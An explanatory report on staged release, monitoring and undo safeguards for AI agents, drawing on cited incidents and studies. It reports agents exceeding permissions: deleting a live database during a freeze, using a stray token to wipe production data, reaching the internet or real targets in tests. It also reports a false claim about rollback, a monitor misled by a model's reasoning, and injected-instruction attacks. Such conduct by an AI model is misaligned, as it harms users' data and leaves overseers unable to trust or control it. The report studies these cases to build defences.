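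During research, OpenAI trains and tests models on machines without internet access, because it can't yet rely on a model's training to prevent harm. Letting staff use a model is much riskier, because the model can then reach the internet and the company's internal messages, source code and infrastructure. Before giving staff access, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around restrictions and how easily monitors can follow its reasoning. It runs more tests before a public release, and outsiders also test the most capable models.

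Companies often release ordinary software to employees first so that any fault affects few people. For an AI model, the number of users is a poor measure of the potential damage, since a few hundred employees can give the model access to more sensitive systems than millions of customers would.

The staff stage has already worked as a canary. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods. When a limited group of staff used it, the model took unwanted actions that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of single actions. It then replayed a small set of the earlier situations with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and restored limited access. OpenAI acknowledges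 that a replayed model doesn't always attempt the same action again. Each situation therefore needs many replays, because a replay with no unwanted actions may mean only that the safeguards had nothing to catch.

OpenAI has also built a way to stop models during research. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, this central system tracks research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop the job. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains how it works:

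1. A monitoring system, which checks the model's reasoning and actions, sends the job's identifier to Control Room.
2. The job asks for the model's next output, as it has to do continually.
3. The software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses.

The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because that software keeps a temporary copy of the permissions. OpenAI is working to eliminate the delay. If Control Room itself fails, the software refuses every request from the jobs Control Room covers. This would be a bad rule for a shop's checkout, but a research job usually loses only time. Control Room covers all research on OpenAI's most capable models, while the company's public services have separate arrangements.

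However fast the switch is, somebody must first decide to use it. On 20 September, an agent in training exploited a configuration fault to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours before it was stopped, 日本時事新聞 reports. OpenAI now stops a job automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. It also halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, which is better evidence that its gates can stop work than a written procedure would be.

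A model keeps changing while it trains, so even a review before each stage leaves a long period of change unreviewed. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run. It regards a full safety case, a complete argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as a goal it has not yet reached.

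### Agents that update themselves

Some AI agents rewrite their own prompts, memory or working methods in response to experience. Nobody may review these changes, and a change that helped with yesterday's tasks may do harm on tomorrow's. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes four states for such an update:

- **Candidate:** the agent has proposed the update, and nobody may alter it further.
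- **Audit-passed:** it has passed tests on fresh data and checks of its permissions.
- **Canary:** it runs with limits on users, tools, data, time or spending.
- **Committed:** it has met criteria set in advance and becomes permanent.

To pass the audit, an update must improve at least one chosen measure by a useful amount without making any protected ability much worse than it was in a fixed reference version. If each update were instead compared with the previous one and allowed to be two points worse, ten updates could lower an ability's score by 20 points. The fixed reference limits the total loss to two points.

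The agent must not change itself during the canary, because the version under observation would no longer be the one that passed the audit. Lonkar considers a small share of live traffic sufficient for an agent that only reads and summarises. An agent that can alter records may need shadow running or a person's approval for each action.

The proposal also corrects for automated judges that score new versions too high. In a simulation, the judge overrated new versions by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a version that was 0.10 worse looked 0.15 better and passed. At least one harmful update passed in 2,997 of 3,000 simulated series of ten updates. When the audit first measured the judge's error against a more reliable method and subtracted it, no harmful updates passed.

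That correction needs many test cases. With 5,000 for the audit and another 5,000 for measuring the judge's error, the method accepted only 66% of the good updates. With 20,000 of each, it accepted all of them. If the more reliable method is a panel of people, no company could afford this for an agent that updates itself every day. The simulation also used artificial scores, so it supports the statistics but doesn't show that the procedure works on a real agent.

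Lonkar warns that restoring an agent's old configuration, like reinstalling old code, does not undo the agent's outside effects, such as cancelled orders. Notes the agent saved to memory under a faulty prompt can also mislead the restored version, so the team should save a copy of the memory before the canary starts.

### Published weights

OpenAI could withdraw its GPT-4o update because the model ran on computers it controlled. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, which let anyone with suitable hardware run the model. The Marketing AI Institute quotes a remark, made in response to the GPT-4o rollback, that nobody can roll back an open-source model this way. The developer can delete its own download page and publish a corrected version, but existing copies will keep working, and their owners may prefer the old version.

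Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the release has no later stages. The developer can still stage it beforehand by offering the model for some weeks only as a service on its own machines, where it can watch for faults and switch the model off. This will miss faults that depend on what people do with the weights, such as training the model further to remove its safeguards.

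## Previewing, limiting and undoing the actions of AI agents

Releasing a model in stages limits how many people get a faulty version, but a version that has passed every stage can still delete a database. Each command an AI agent runs on a live system is itself a change and needs the same safeguards as any other change. In two well-known incidents, most of those safeguards were missing.

### Replit, July 2025

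Replit is a platform where people build and host software by describing what they want to an AI agent. Jason Lemkin, who founded the software community SaaStr, was trying it in July 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted his live database during a freeze on all changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. SFist (2025) adds that the agent had instructions to show every proposed change before making it.

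The agent then told Lemkin that rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked, according to his posts, which LatestLY reproduces. (Fortune describes the recovery as manual, but Lemkin's posts are the more direct source.) An agent can make a confident claim about backups without having checked them. This agent's explanation that it had "panicked" is equally weak evidence of what went wrong.

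Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised to separate development databases from live ones and to add a mode in which the agent can only plan. He also pointed out that users could restore a backup with one click, NDTV reports. Developers of new apps then had to move database changes into production by hand, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. Replit has since added a preview, and the publishing step flags changes that could remove data and lets users test their app on an updated copy of the live database, according to Replit's *Production databases*.

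### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the loss of its database in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, posted on Saturday 25 April 2026. He wrote that the deletion happened the previous afternoon, Friday 24 April. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) gives the date as 25 April, but Crane's own dating is more reliable.

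The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in the staging environment (a copy of the system for testing), it found that a credential didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a virtual disk at the hosting company Railway. It used an access token, which works like a password for programs, that it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it gave full access to the account. The agent's single request deleted the live database within nine seconds. The backups seemed to have been deleted too, and the newest one Crane could find was three months old.

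Crane put that old copy into service and spent Saturday helping rental firms reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. On Sunday, Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting him. According to Railway's account, given by Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the customer got all its data back, and the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable in the control panel. Railway also keeps separate disaster backups at another site and hasn't said which copy it used. As at Atlassian in 2022, the data survived, but customers had to work without it until it was restored.

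Crane complained that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab says that Railway already offered narrower ones, though its website didn't make the choice obvious. They may be talking about different limits. Railway's narrower tokens restrict which projects and environments a program can reach, while Crane wanted a token that could perform only a single task.

| What went wrong | Missing safeguard |
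|---|---|
| Replit: the freeze and the approval rule were only instructions to the agent | A platform that removes write access during a freeze and holds each change until a person approves it |
| Replit: an agent doing development work could change live data | Separate databases with separate passwords |
| Replit: the agent was wrong about rollback | A tested restore procedure that doesn't depend on the agent |
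| PocketOS: the agent found a token in an unrelated file | Credentials stored where the agent can't read them |
| PocketOS: a token for web addresses could delete a database | A token limited to one task and one environment |
| PocketOS: the deletion took effect at once | Soft deletion for requests from programs |
| PocketOS: the backups disappeared from view with the database | Backups under a separate account, and a practised way to find them |

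Railway already waited 48 hours before carrying out deletions that a person made in the control panel, and it now does the same for deletions requested by programs. A canary would not have helped in either incident, because a single command did all the damage in each.

### Sorting actions by how far they can be undone

A person can't usefully approve every command an agent runs, so the team has to decide which ones need approval. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five classes of action, based on what somebody could do if an action succeeded exactly as requested but the request turned out to be a mistake.

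| Class | Way back | Example in the shop | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing has changed | Look up an order | Act alone |
| R1 | The agent can restore a saved earlier state, and nobody outside has seen the change | Edit an unpublished product description | Act, then notify |
| R2 | A known further action gives an acceptable result at a limited cost | Book a courier with a $5 cancellation fee | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
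| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Change who can log in to the warehouse system | Ask every time |
| R4 | None | Email a customer, or delete the only copy of a file | Never act without explicit permission |

An action with several effects belongs in the highest class that applies to any of them, and an unfamiliar tool counts as R4 until someone classifies it. A team can lower the class for overwriting a private file to R1 if software confirms before each change that it has saved a copy. If the save fails, the original class applies. Saving a copy can't lower the class for sending an email, because the recipient may already have read it.

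Waghmare and Sufi applied draft labels to 536 tools that companies and developers offer to agents. They put 115 (57%) of the 203 tools that change something in R4. The labels are judgements about a catalogue of tools and don't show how often agents use each one. They are also uncertain, since only 75 of the 148 ratings matched the draft when Sufi reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Another 67 were stricter than the draft. A team should therefore classify the tools it actually uses and write down its reasons, so that others can challenge them.

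It should also test each method that is supposed to undo an action. Git, a program that tracks changes to code, has a documented way to undo saving a version, so the draft labels put that action in R1. When Waghmare and Sufi tried this undo while merging two versions, it restored the files, but Git lost the record that a merge was in progress. Reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text in a simple form in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari.

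Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 2,158 recorded runs of one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to see when a guard based on the classes would have requested approval. In some runs, attackers had placed hidden instructions in the material the agent read. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could identify the action responsible in 29 of them. The guard flagged all 29, while a simple rule requiring approval before any change flagged 18. In 1,209 harmless runs, the guard led to 1,904 approval requests and the simple rule led to 1,895.

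The guard made all 11 extra catches because it treats opening a web page as a possible leak once an agent has read any data, since the request can carry data out. Without this feature, it catches the same 18 as the simple rule. The test is therefore better evidence for watching web requests than for the five classes. Both rules would have interrupted people about 1.6 times per harmless run, often enough that many would probably start approving actions without reading them.

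### Refunding 10,000 customers

Suppose the shop wrongly charged 10,000 customers a $4 delivery fee, and the team asks an agent to refund the $40,000. The team can do this in seven steps: classify the action, preview it, limit its scope and rate, save the prior state, act on a small batch, check the result, and extend the action to more customers.

Looking up the orders is R0. A mistaken refund is probably R3, because the shop may have to ask the customer to return the money. An email announcing the refund is R4. If the agent treats "refund and notify" as one action, the whole job is R4, so the team should separate the two. A person can approve the wording of the email once, and the shop can send it to each customer after confirming that customer's refund.

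For the preview, the agent lists order numbers, amounts and reasons without paying anyone. A separate program, which the agent can't edit, checks the list against the shop's records. It might find that the list has 10,200 lines because 200 orders went out in two parcels and appear twice. Paying from that list would cost an extra $800. After the agent corrects the list, a person approves it, and nobody may change it after that. Making the payments then needs no judgement, so an ordinary program can do it without giving the agent access to the payment system.

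The limits should apply to that program too, because it can have bugs. Its access to the payment system should allow only refunds, only for orders on the list, up to $4 each and $40,000 in total. The program also needs a speed limit. At 50 refunds a second, it would finish in 200 seconds, before anyone could react to a fault. At 20 a minute, a fault that takes 15 minutes to notice affects at most 300 customers and $1,200. The whole job then takes eight hours and 20 minutes of running time, which is acceptable for refunds.

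Some jobs, such as repairing a failing service, need an agent's judgement throughout. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) describes a way to limit what the agent can do in such jobs. The agent can propose only seven kinds of operation, and a program checks each proposal's target and possible conflicts before running it. If the program rejects a proposal, it returns the reason, and the agent can try up to three times. The limit to seven kinds holds whatever the agent's instructions or mistakes, but the designers still have to choose those kinds well.

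Before the first payment, the shop saves each order's payment status and any earlier refunds so the team can later work out who received what. Each refund's identifier, which guards against paying twice, comes from its order number. Just before each payment, the program also checks whether the customer has received a refund since the team approved the list.

The program then pays in batches:

| Batch | Refunds | Money | Check before the next batch |
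|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20, chosen to cover every payment method and currency | $80 | A person compares each refund with the payment company's records |
| 2 | 300, chosen at random | $1,200 | A program compares all of them, and a person reads the complaints |
| 3 | 2,000 | $8,000 | The same, plus a comparison of how many customers contact support |
| 4 | 7,680 | $30,720 | A final comparison of the whole list |

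The checks use the payment company's records because a program or agent may report a success that didn't happen. If the 300 random refunds are all correct, the rule of three puts the fault rate below about 1%, or about 100 refunds in the full list. Customers still waiting for their refunds are the control group. If refunded customers contact support much more often than waiting ones, something is probably wrong even if the amounts match.

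The team should decide in advance what will stop the refunds, such as one order being refunded twice. A missed refund is much less serious, because the shop can pay it later. So if the program can't tell whether a refund went through, and the payment company doesn't detect repeat requests, the program should leave that order for a person. People make four decisions, one to approve the list and three to start the later batches, instead of approving 10,000 refunds one at a time.

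### Searching for a way back before acting

The shop's team classified its refunds by hand, whereas in *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), software looks for a way to undo each action just before the agent takes it. For each tool, a person first writes down which other tool reverses it, under what conditions and with what loss. When a customer service agent is about to change a booking, POLAR combines these entries with the booking's current details to build a sequence of actions that would undo the change.

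Each inverse action gets a score between 0 and 1. An exact reversal scores as high as the author's confidence in the entry. For a partial one, POLAR reduces that confidence by the expected loss, and an action with no way back scores 0. The weakest step determines the score of the whole sequence, and POLAR refuses the agent's action if the score is below 0.80. Suppose undoing a change to a trip would take an exact reversal that scores 0.95 and a cancellation with a fee:

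```
cancellation:    0.95 × (1 − 0.30) = 0.665
whole sequence:  min(0.95, 0.665)  = 0.665   → refuse
```

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The average task score was higher with POLAR than with no guard in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four of the six models improved on the airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. Five of the six got worse on the shop tasks, and one model's score fell from 0.46 to 0.21. These scores measure how well the agent completed its tasks, so they don't measure how much harm POLAR prevented.

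The shop results make sense because customers often want things that are hard to reverse, such as cancelling an order, and a guard that refuses them stops the agent from doing its job. Reversibility is a better basis for deciding who must approve an action than for deciding whether to allow it. POLAR can also ask the customer to confirm, but Kang and colleagues report comparative scores only for the version that refuses.

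Another approach is to build tools whose actions are easier to undo. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) argue in *Revisable by Design* that how hard an action is to undo depends on the tools, and that a better model can't make it easier once the agent has acted. For example, the shop could give its agent a tool that holds each email for ten minutes, during which anyone can cancel it. Railway's 48-hour delay works the same way, since it makes a deletion reversible without any change to the agent.

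### Undo stacks and compensating actions

Some systems record an agent's actions as it works so that they can be undone. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of agents that repairs failures in cloud services. The agents carry out actions in short groups and keep a list, or stack, of what they have done. Software measures the severity of the failure before and after each group. If the failure has become worse, an undo agent reverses the actions, starting with the most recent.

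Suppose the shop's site is slow, and an agent starts two new servers and then redirects traffic to them. The site gets even slower, so the undo agent moves the traffic back and then shuts down the new servers. If it shut down the servers first, customers' requests would go to servers that no longer exist. Once the site is back in its original state, the agents can try a different repair.

Chen and colleagues report that STRATUS fixed at least 1.5 times as many failures as earlier agents on two sets of test problems. However, the method can only reverse actions that have a known inverse, and it detects only the harm that its severity measure covers. For example, if an agent speeds up a shopping site by deleting old orders, a measure based on response times will count the repair as a success.

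*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies the saga method of compensating actions to groups of AI agents. If an agent books a hotel and a train and then can't get a flight, the system cancels the train and then the hotel. It also records which steps depend on which, so it can work out what else to change when something fails. According to Kang and colleagues, a language model, rather than a programmer, writes the compensating actions when it plans the task. The model can therefore handle tasks that nobody programmed in advance, but it may write a cancellation that doesn't work. The shop could limit this risk by having the model choose only from compensating actions that people have already tested.

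An agent often doesn't need to undo everything. If a customer changes the travel dates halfway through a booking, Zhai and colleagues' method goes back only to the first action that conflicts with the new dates. In their tests with simulated tools, this wasted about a fifteenth as many completed steps as starting again, and the results were about as good.

### Restoring the agent itself

An agent's memory of what it has done also has to match the state of the system. If the team restores yesterday's files but not the agent's memory, the agent may assume that today's work is still there. Few researchers have addressed this. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents' memory and other lasting state, and found a rollback mechanism in only 27. None of the 435 reported how often recovery from corrupted state succeeded or what it cost. Ding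 and colleagues describe the counts as rough estimates, but they searched specifically for work on rollback, so the shortage is probably real.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves an agent's context (everything the model has in view) and its working files together before each decision. An agent that gets stuck can choose an earlier checkpoint and write a note about what it has learned. The software then restores the context and files and adds the note, so the agent doesn't just repeat its mistake. GPT-5.4 completed 62% of 82 engineering tasks without rewinding. Rewinding gave a higher success rate than continuing, starting again with notes, or having a safety reviewer reject risky actions. Replit's checkpoints also cover code, database contents and the agent's memory, according to its *Checkpoints and rollbacks*.

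None of this reverses payments or emails, and an agent restored to an earlier checkpoint can repeat them. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) had an agent make a payment, then restored it to a checkpoint from just before. The restored agent had no memory of the payment and made it again in all ten trials. In ten runs without a restore, it never paid twice. The trials used one model and a simulated bank, and ten are too few to establish an exact rate, but the results are compatible with any true repeat rate above about 74%.

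The simulated bank checked for duplicate payments by comparing reference numbers, but the restored agent made up a new number each time, so the bank accepted the second payment as new. An ordinary program can store its reference number and send it again, whereas a language model may write a slightly different request each time. In the refund example, the identifier comes from the order number and is already in the approved list, so a restarted job would send the same identifier.

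A restored agent can also regain a single-use approval that it has used. In the tests, a service that checked only whether the approval was genuine accepted it again, while one that kept a record of used approvals rejected it. Zheng and colleagues propose a log outside the agent that returns the original result if the agent repeats an action, but blocks the action if its substance has changed. A second language model would judge whether it has changed. They haven't tested this proposal.

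The software around the model can cause repeats too. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) tested five frameworks for building agents, mostly without running a model. CrewAI repeated finished steps after a restore, contrary to its documentation. LangGraph avoided this after a normal pause but not after a crash. When several processes resumed the same paused LangGraph task at once, nearly all of them carried out the action that a person had approved once. If the shop's refund job had this fault, one approval could pay out a whole batch of refunds several times. Khan fixes the fault with a shared record that lets the first process claim the approval and refuses the others.

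### How much freedom in each environment

The damage an agent can do depends heavily on where it works, so a team can allow more in a test system than in production. The shop might use these levels:

| Environment | The agent may act alone | A person must approve | The agent has no access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox with invented data | Anything inside it | Connections to the internet | Staging and production |
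| Staging | Installing new versions, changing test data | Deleting anything other teams use | Production passwords and live payment systems |
| Production | R0 actions, R1 actions with a confirmed copy, R2 actions within a budget | Larger R2 actions, and all R3 and R4 actions | Deleting backups, raising its own limits |

The last column matters most. PocketOS's agent was working in staging, but it found a token that also worked in production, so the two environments weren't really separate. A team can test whether its own agent can reach production by logging in with the agent's account and trying to read a production password or delete a harmless production record. The team should also search the files the agent can read for forgotten tokens.

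Hosting companies provide some of the necessary controls. According to Abdelwahab, administrators on Railway can mark an environment as restricted, so that other members can trigger a deployment there but can't see its settings, logs or stored passwords. Railway also collects edits to a project into a list that someone can review, and applies them only when that person presses a button. The same rules apply to an agent that works through a restricted account. These rules wouldn't have helped PocketOS, because its agent used a token with full access.

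A team can widen an agent's permissions one kind of action at a time. Suppose people have approved the agent's last 300 courier bookings without correcting any. By the rule of three, fewer than about 1% of similar bookings are likely to be wrong. The team might then let the agent make bookings alone, up to $50 a day, while a person checks a sample each week. The bookings don't show whether the agent can handle refunds, and the count should start again when the team changes the model, its instructions or its tools.

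## Where staged release stops working for AI actions

The shop's agent earned its $50 budget by making courier bookings that were small, similar to one another and cheap to cancel. Staged release works well for such actions. But it can fail, however carefully the team applies it, if the shop wants an agent to publish a safety warning or pay for a building.

### Six conditions, four actions

Staged release limits harm reliably only if:

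1. The team can apply the change in fractions.
2. The first group resembles the rest.
3. Harm shows during the wait between stages.
4. The groups fail separately.
5. Whatever the team is testing behaves the same at small and large scale.
6. The controls for stopping and undoing the change lie outside its reach.

Suppose the shop gives an agent four jobs. It must convert the prices in the database to whole cents, refund a $4 delivery fee to 10,000 customers, publish a warning that a kettle may overheat, and pay $2 million for a warehouse by a bank transfer that nobody can recall once it settles.

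| Condition | Database migration | Bulk refunds | Public warning | $2 million payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works in fractions | Yes, except for dropping the old column | Yes | No, because a few readers can pass it on | Only if the seller accepts instalments |
| First group resembles the rest | If it includes old and unusual records | If it covers every payment method and currency | Test readers differ from the public | There is no rest |
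| Harm shows during the wait | Usually, though faults in monthly invoices may not | Usually, in the payment company's records | Only after the public has read it | Perhaps weeks after the money has gone |
| Groups fail separately | Partly, because all batches share one database | Yes, unless the approved list is wrong | There are no groups | There are no groups |
| Same behaviour at any scale | Not always, because a large copy can overload the database | Mostly | No, because the reaction depends on the audience | No, because a $1 test skips the decision to buy |
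| Stop and undo out of reach | Yes, with backups under a separate account | Stop yes, but undo needs the customers' help | Stop only before publication | Stop only before settlement |

The migration comes closest to meeting all six conditions. Its main weakness is scale, but small batches and a rehearsal on a full-sized copy of the database largely address that.

The refunds are hard to undo, but staging them limits how many customers the shop would have to ask for money back.

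The warning and the payment fail the first condition. That makes most of the others irrelevant, because there are no later groups for a small first group to protect.

They are also hard to undo. By Waghmare and Sufi's standard, nobody can fully reverse a warning that outsiders have read, even if the shop deletes the page a minute later. Zhai and colleagues, however, count a sent email as something a correction can fix. That is reasonable for a wrong delivery time, but a false claim that a manufacturer's kettle is dangerous may do lasting damage. The team should therefore classify a message by its content as well as by the tool that sends it.

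### Why the practices still suit most agent work

Canaries and staged rollouts don't require anyone to trust the change. A cap of 5% of traffic holds whether a programmer or an AI model made the mistake. Lonkar treats a canary's limits on exposure separately from the statistical evidence that a change is good. If the shop's program can pay out only $80 in its first batch of refunds, a fault in that batch can cost at most $80, even if every earlier test was misleading.

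Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, takes a similar position in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026), drawing on corporate security. Companies already restrict and log what powerful employees can do, because anyone with access to important systems can make a mistake or come under an attacker's control. Nadella wants companies to treat AI models the same way, without assuming the models are malicious.

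Much of the work companies give to agents is also repetitive. Answering customers, booking couriers and correcting product descriptions all consist of many small actions, which a team can easily release in stages.

The record that builds up is real evidence because it comes from live orders and real customers, which a test environment lacks. Teams also have little else to rely on. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) reports that there is no widely accepted standard for how much testing an agent needs, and that developers make their own judgement for each project.

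### Actions with no 5% version

A team can't stage a single decisive action. If an AI agent is buying a warehouse for a shop, for example, the shop could first send the seller $1 to confirm that the account exists and that the agent copied the number correctly. But the payment wouldn't show whether the account belongs to the real seller or whether the shop should buy the warehouse.

The best response is to redesign the action where possible. Zhai and colleagues suggest postponing irreversible steps. For the warehouse, the shop could have a lawyer hold the money until ownership transfers, and could get it back before then. If the seller is still constructing the building, the shop could instead pay ten instalments of $200,000, each after an inspector approves a finished part. A fraud discovered after the first instalment would then cost a tenth as much. The seller may refuse these terms or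 charge more for them, and there is no time to arrange them if the action must happen immediately.

For the kettle warning, the shop can show a draft to an engineer, a lawyer and a few staff who know nothing about the fault. They may catch a wrong model number or an ambiguous sentence, but they can't predict how the public will react. Customers keep using the kettle during the review, so the team has to weigh the harm from an error against the harm from another hour's delay, as it would with an urgent security patch.

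Even with these measures, some actions cannot be undone, and the shop needs to check each of those decisions individually. Somebody can call the seller on a number from the signed contract to confirm the account details, and a second person can read the contract without first seeing the agent's summary. The agent can prepare the transfer but should have no means of sending it. These checks are slow, which is acceptable because the shop buys a warehouse perhaps once in ten years.

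### What 300 clean actions leave open

The shop's 300 correct courier bookings support the 1% limit only for similar bookings. Booking couriers doesn't require an agent to detect a forged invoice, so those bookings provide almost no evidence that it can. Lonkar's statistical guarantees likewise hold only for the kinds of cases that the team specified before the test.

Even if the 1% limit did apply to the warehouse payment, it would be much too loose. Suppose a wrong booking costs $5 to cancel. At a failure rate of 1%, the shop's expected loss on the 300 bookings would be $15. At the same rate, the expected loss on a single $2 million payment is $20,000. To reduce that to $15, the failure rate would have to be below one in 133,000, and the team would need about 400,000 payments without a failure to show that it was.

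A team could raise the agent's limit in steps. If it started at $50 and doubled the limit after every 300 clean payments, the limit would pass $2 million after 16 doublings and 4,800 payments. The last 300 could be up to $1.6 million each, and few shops make that many payments of that size. The method works well up to the size of payment that the shop makes every week, and the agent may not need a higher limit.

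The team could get a little more evidence from old decisions by giving the agent the documents from 40 past purchases and asking what it would have done. If all 40 answers are sound, the failure rate for such purchases is probably below about 7%. This test is useful for judging whether the agent can assist with the work, but it is too weak to justify letting the agent make payments on its own.

Success on short tasks is also a poor guide to success on long ones. Huo and colleagues explain that one early misjudgement can carry through an agent's later steps and cause a failure only at the end. Suppose one step in 5,000 goes seriously wrong, steps fail independently, and the agent never notices its errors. A five-step booking would fail 0.1% of the time, so the team could easily see 300 bookings succeed in a row. A 2,000-step job would fail about a third of the time. The team can limit how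 far an error carries by having a program or person check the work every 50 steps, if the check can detect the errors that matter.

### A simulation connected to real systems

A serious failure can be rare on average but common in one unusual situation. In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. One outside company had built all the tests. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

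Anthropic's July report had described three of the incidents, which Anthropic found by reviewing 141,006 test runs. These incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 300 from all the runs reviewed would have had a nearly 99% chance of including none of the six.

An agent can fail much more often once the unusual situation arises. Anthropic later built simulated exercises that the models could complete only by going beyond the permitted targets. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use because the software running the exercises was set up to provoke bad behaviour. Even so, they suggest that an agent may have a long clean record only because it hasn't yet met the situation in which it fails.

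A team can create such situations deliberately. It can give the agent an impossible task, a misleading file name or a password it has no reason to use, and watch what it does. Anthropic has added such exercises to its tests before release. They are worth the effort, but they cover only situations that somebody has thought of. Anthropic had no warning of misbehaviour this severe from its earlier audits, and it considers it likely that other gaps remain.

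The incidents also did not meet the condition that harm should show during the wait. The fourth happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August because its first search had missed a set of records. A wider search of about 481 million records found no further cases of similar severity. No reasonable bake time would have lasted seven months. A monitor that stops a run as soon as the run reaches the internet would have removed the need to wait, and Anthropic has since introduced one.

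The test system's isolation depended on its configuration, which was wrong. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the isolation had worked as planned. PocketOS's staging environment had a similar defect, because a forgotten token connected it to production. Before an agent starts, a team can have a simple program try to reach an outside address from the same environment, and cancel the test if the program succeeds. The team should repeat the check during long runs, since someone may change the network.

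Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly described their surroundings as simulated. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had also pursued their tasks recklessly and tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real. An agent's statement that an action is harmless is therefore a poor reason to allow it. The program that approves actions should check which systems each action would reach, using information the agent can't edit.

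One of the models, an internal research model, stopped its attack when it identified the target as real. When Anthropic reran the model from the same point, it stopped only about 5.5% of the time. Huo and colleagues warn that an agent can pass a test once and fail it the next time with nothing changed. A single good outcome, even in a dangerous situation, is therefore weak evidence that the agent will behave well again.

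A capable system may also act differently when it believes it is being tested, so the team should keep spending limits, access restrictions and monitoring in place after the trial ends.

### Many agents running one model

Staging and redundancy both depend on parts of a system failing independently. Suppose the shop uses 100 agents to pay suppliers' invoices, and each has a 1% chance of misreading a new invoice format. If they err independently, the shop should expect one mistake on average, and the chance of ten or more is below one in ten million. If all 100 run the same model and share the same weakness, the average is still one, but there is a 99% chance of no mistakes and a 1% chance of 100.

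Copies of a model can repeat the same error. Anthropic's assessment describes four separate runs of Claude Opus 4.7 that attacked the same wrong target, a real company that shared its name with the fictional one in the exercise. All four runs had the same instructions, so we can't infer from them how often copies doing different work would make the same error.

A canary that compares two groups of agents may miss a fault in the model they share, so the shop also needs a fixed limit on a measure such as the share of payments that suppliers dispute.

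Shared faults also make a first trial more informative. If every agent misreads the new invoice format, the shop will discover the problem by giving one such invoice to one agent and waiting for the result. The danger is greatest when a new format reaches all the agents at once, such as when a large supplier changes its invoices overnight. The shop can send any unfamiliar format to one agent first, just as it would load a new price list on two servers before the rest.

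A second model can check the first. Nadella recommends that companies not depend on a single model for an important result or let a model verify its own work. A second model helps only to the extent that its weaknesses differ from the first's. Anthropic tested a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.8 on the records of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5's reasoning persuaded it that the systems were simulated. When Anthropic removed that reasoning and left the actions, the monitor flagged about 50%. Two versions of the same model may not differ enough. Opus 4.7 and the newer Opus 5 almost never chose to back off at the point where the research model began to engage systems near its target.

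Ordinary programs don't make the same errors as a model, so they are better for enforcing final limits. A payment program can reject any amount that doesn't match the purchase order, whatever the agents conclude. The shop also needs a limit for all the agents together. If each of the 100 agents may spend $50 a day, a shared fault can cost $5,000 a day without any agent exceeding its budget. A combined limit of $500 a day would cut that possible loss by 90%, but it might also block legitimate payments on a busy day.

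### The power to stop a model

In an October 2026 essay, Nadella calls for an emergency brake, so that an authorised person can always pause or shut down a model in the middle of a task. He also argues that the controls should sit outside the model, where it can't bypass them, and that people should be able to establish what the model did without relying on its own account.

A month earlier, Microsoft had taken up the same problem by drafting rules for its in-house models (BNN Bloomberg, *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*, 2026). Microsoft wants the 37-page draft to guide development from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the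 rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

An outside brake still works if a model doesn't behave as trained, and a model that accepts shutdown gives some protection if the brake fails to cover a case. But Microsoft can't tell from a written rule whether a model will follow it. It would have to interrupt models during many kinds of work, including tasks they are close to finishing, and like any sample, those tests could miss some failures. Nadella's essay deliberately sets aside alignment (whether a model's aims match people's intentions). It also leaves the containment of more advanced models to technologies and standards that the industry hasn't developed yet.

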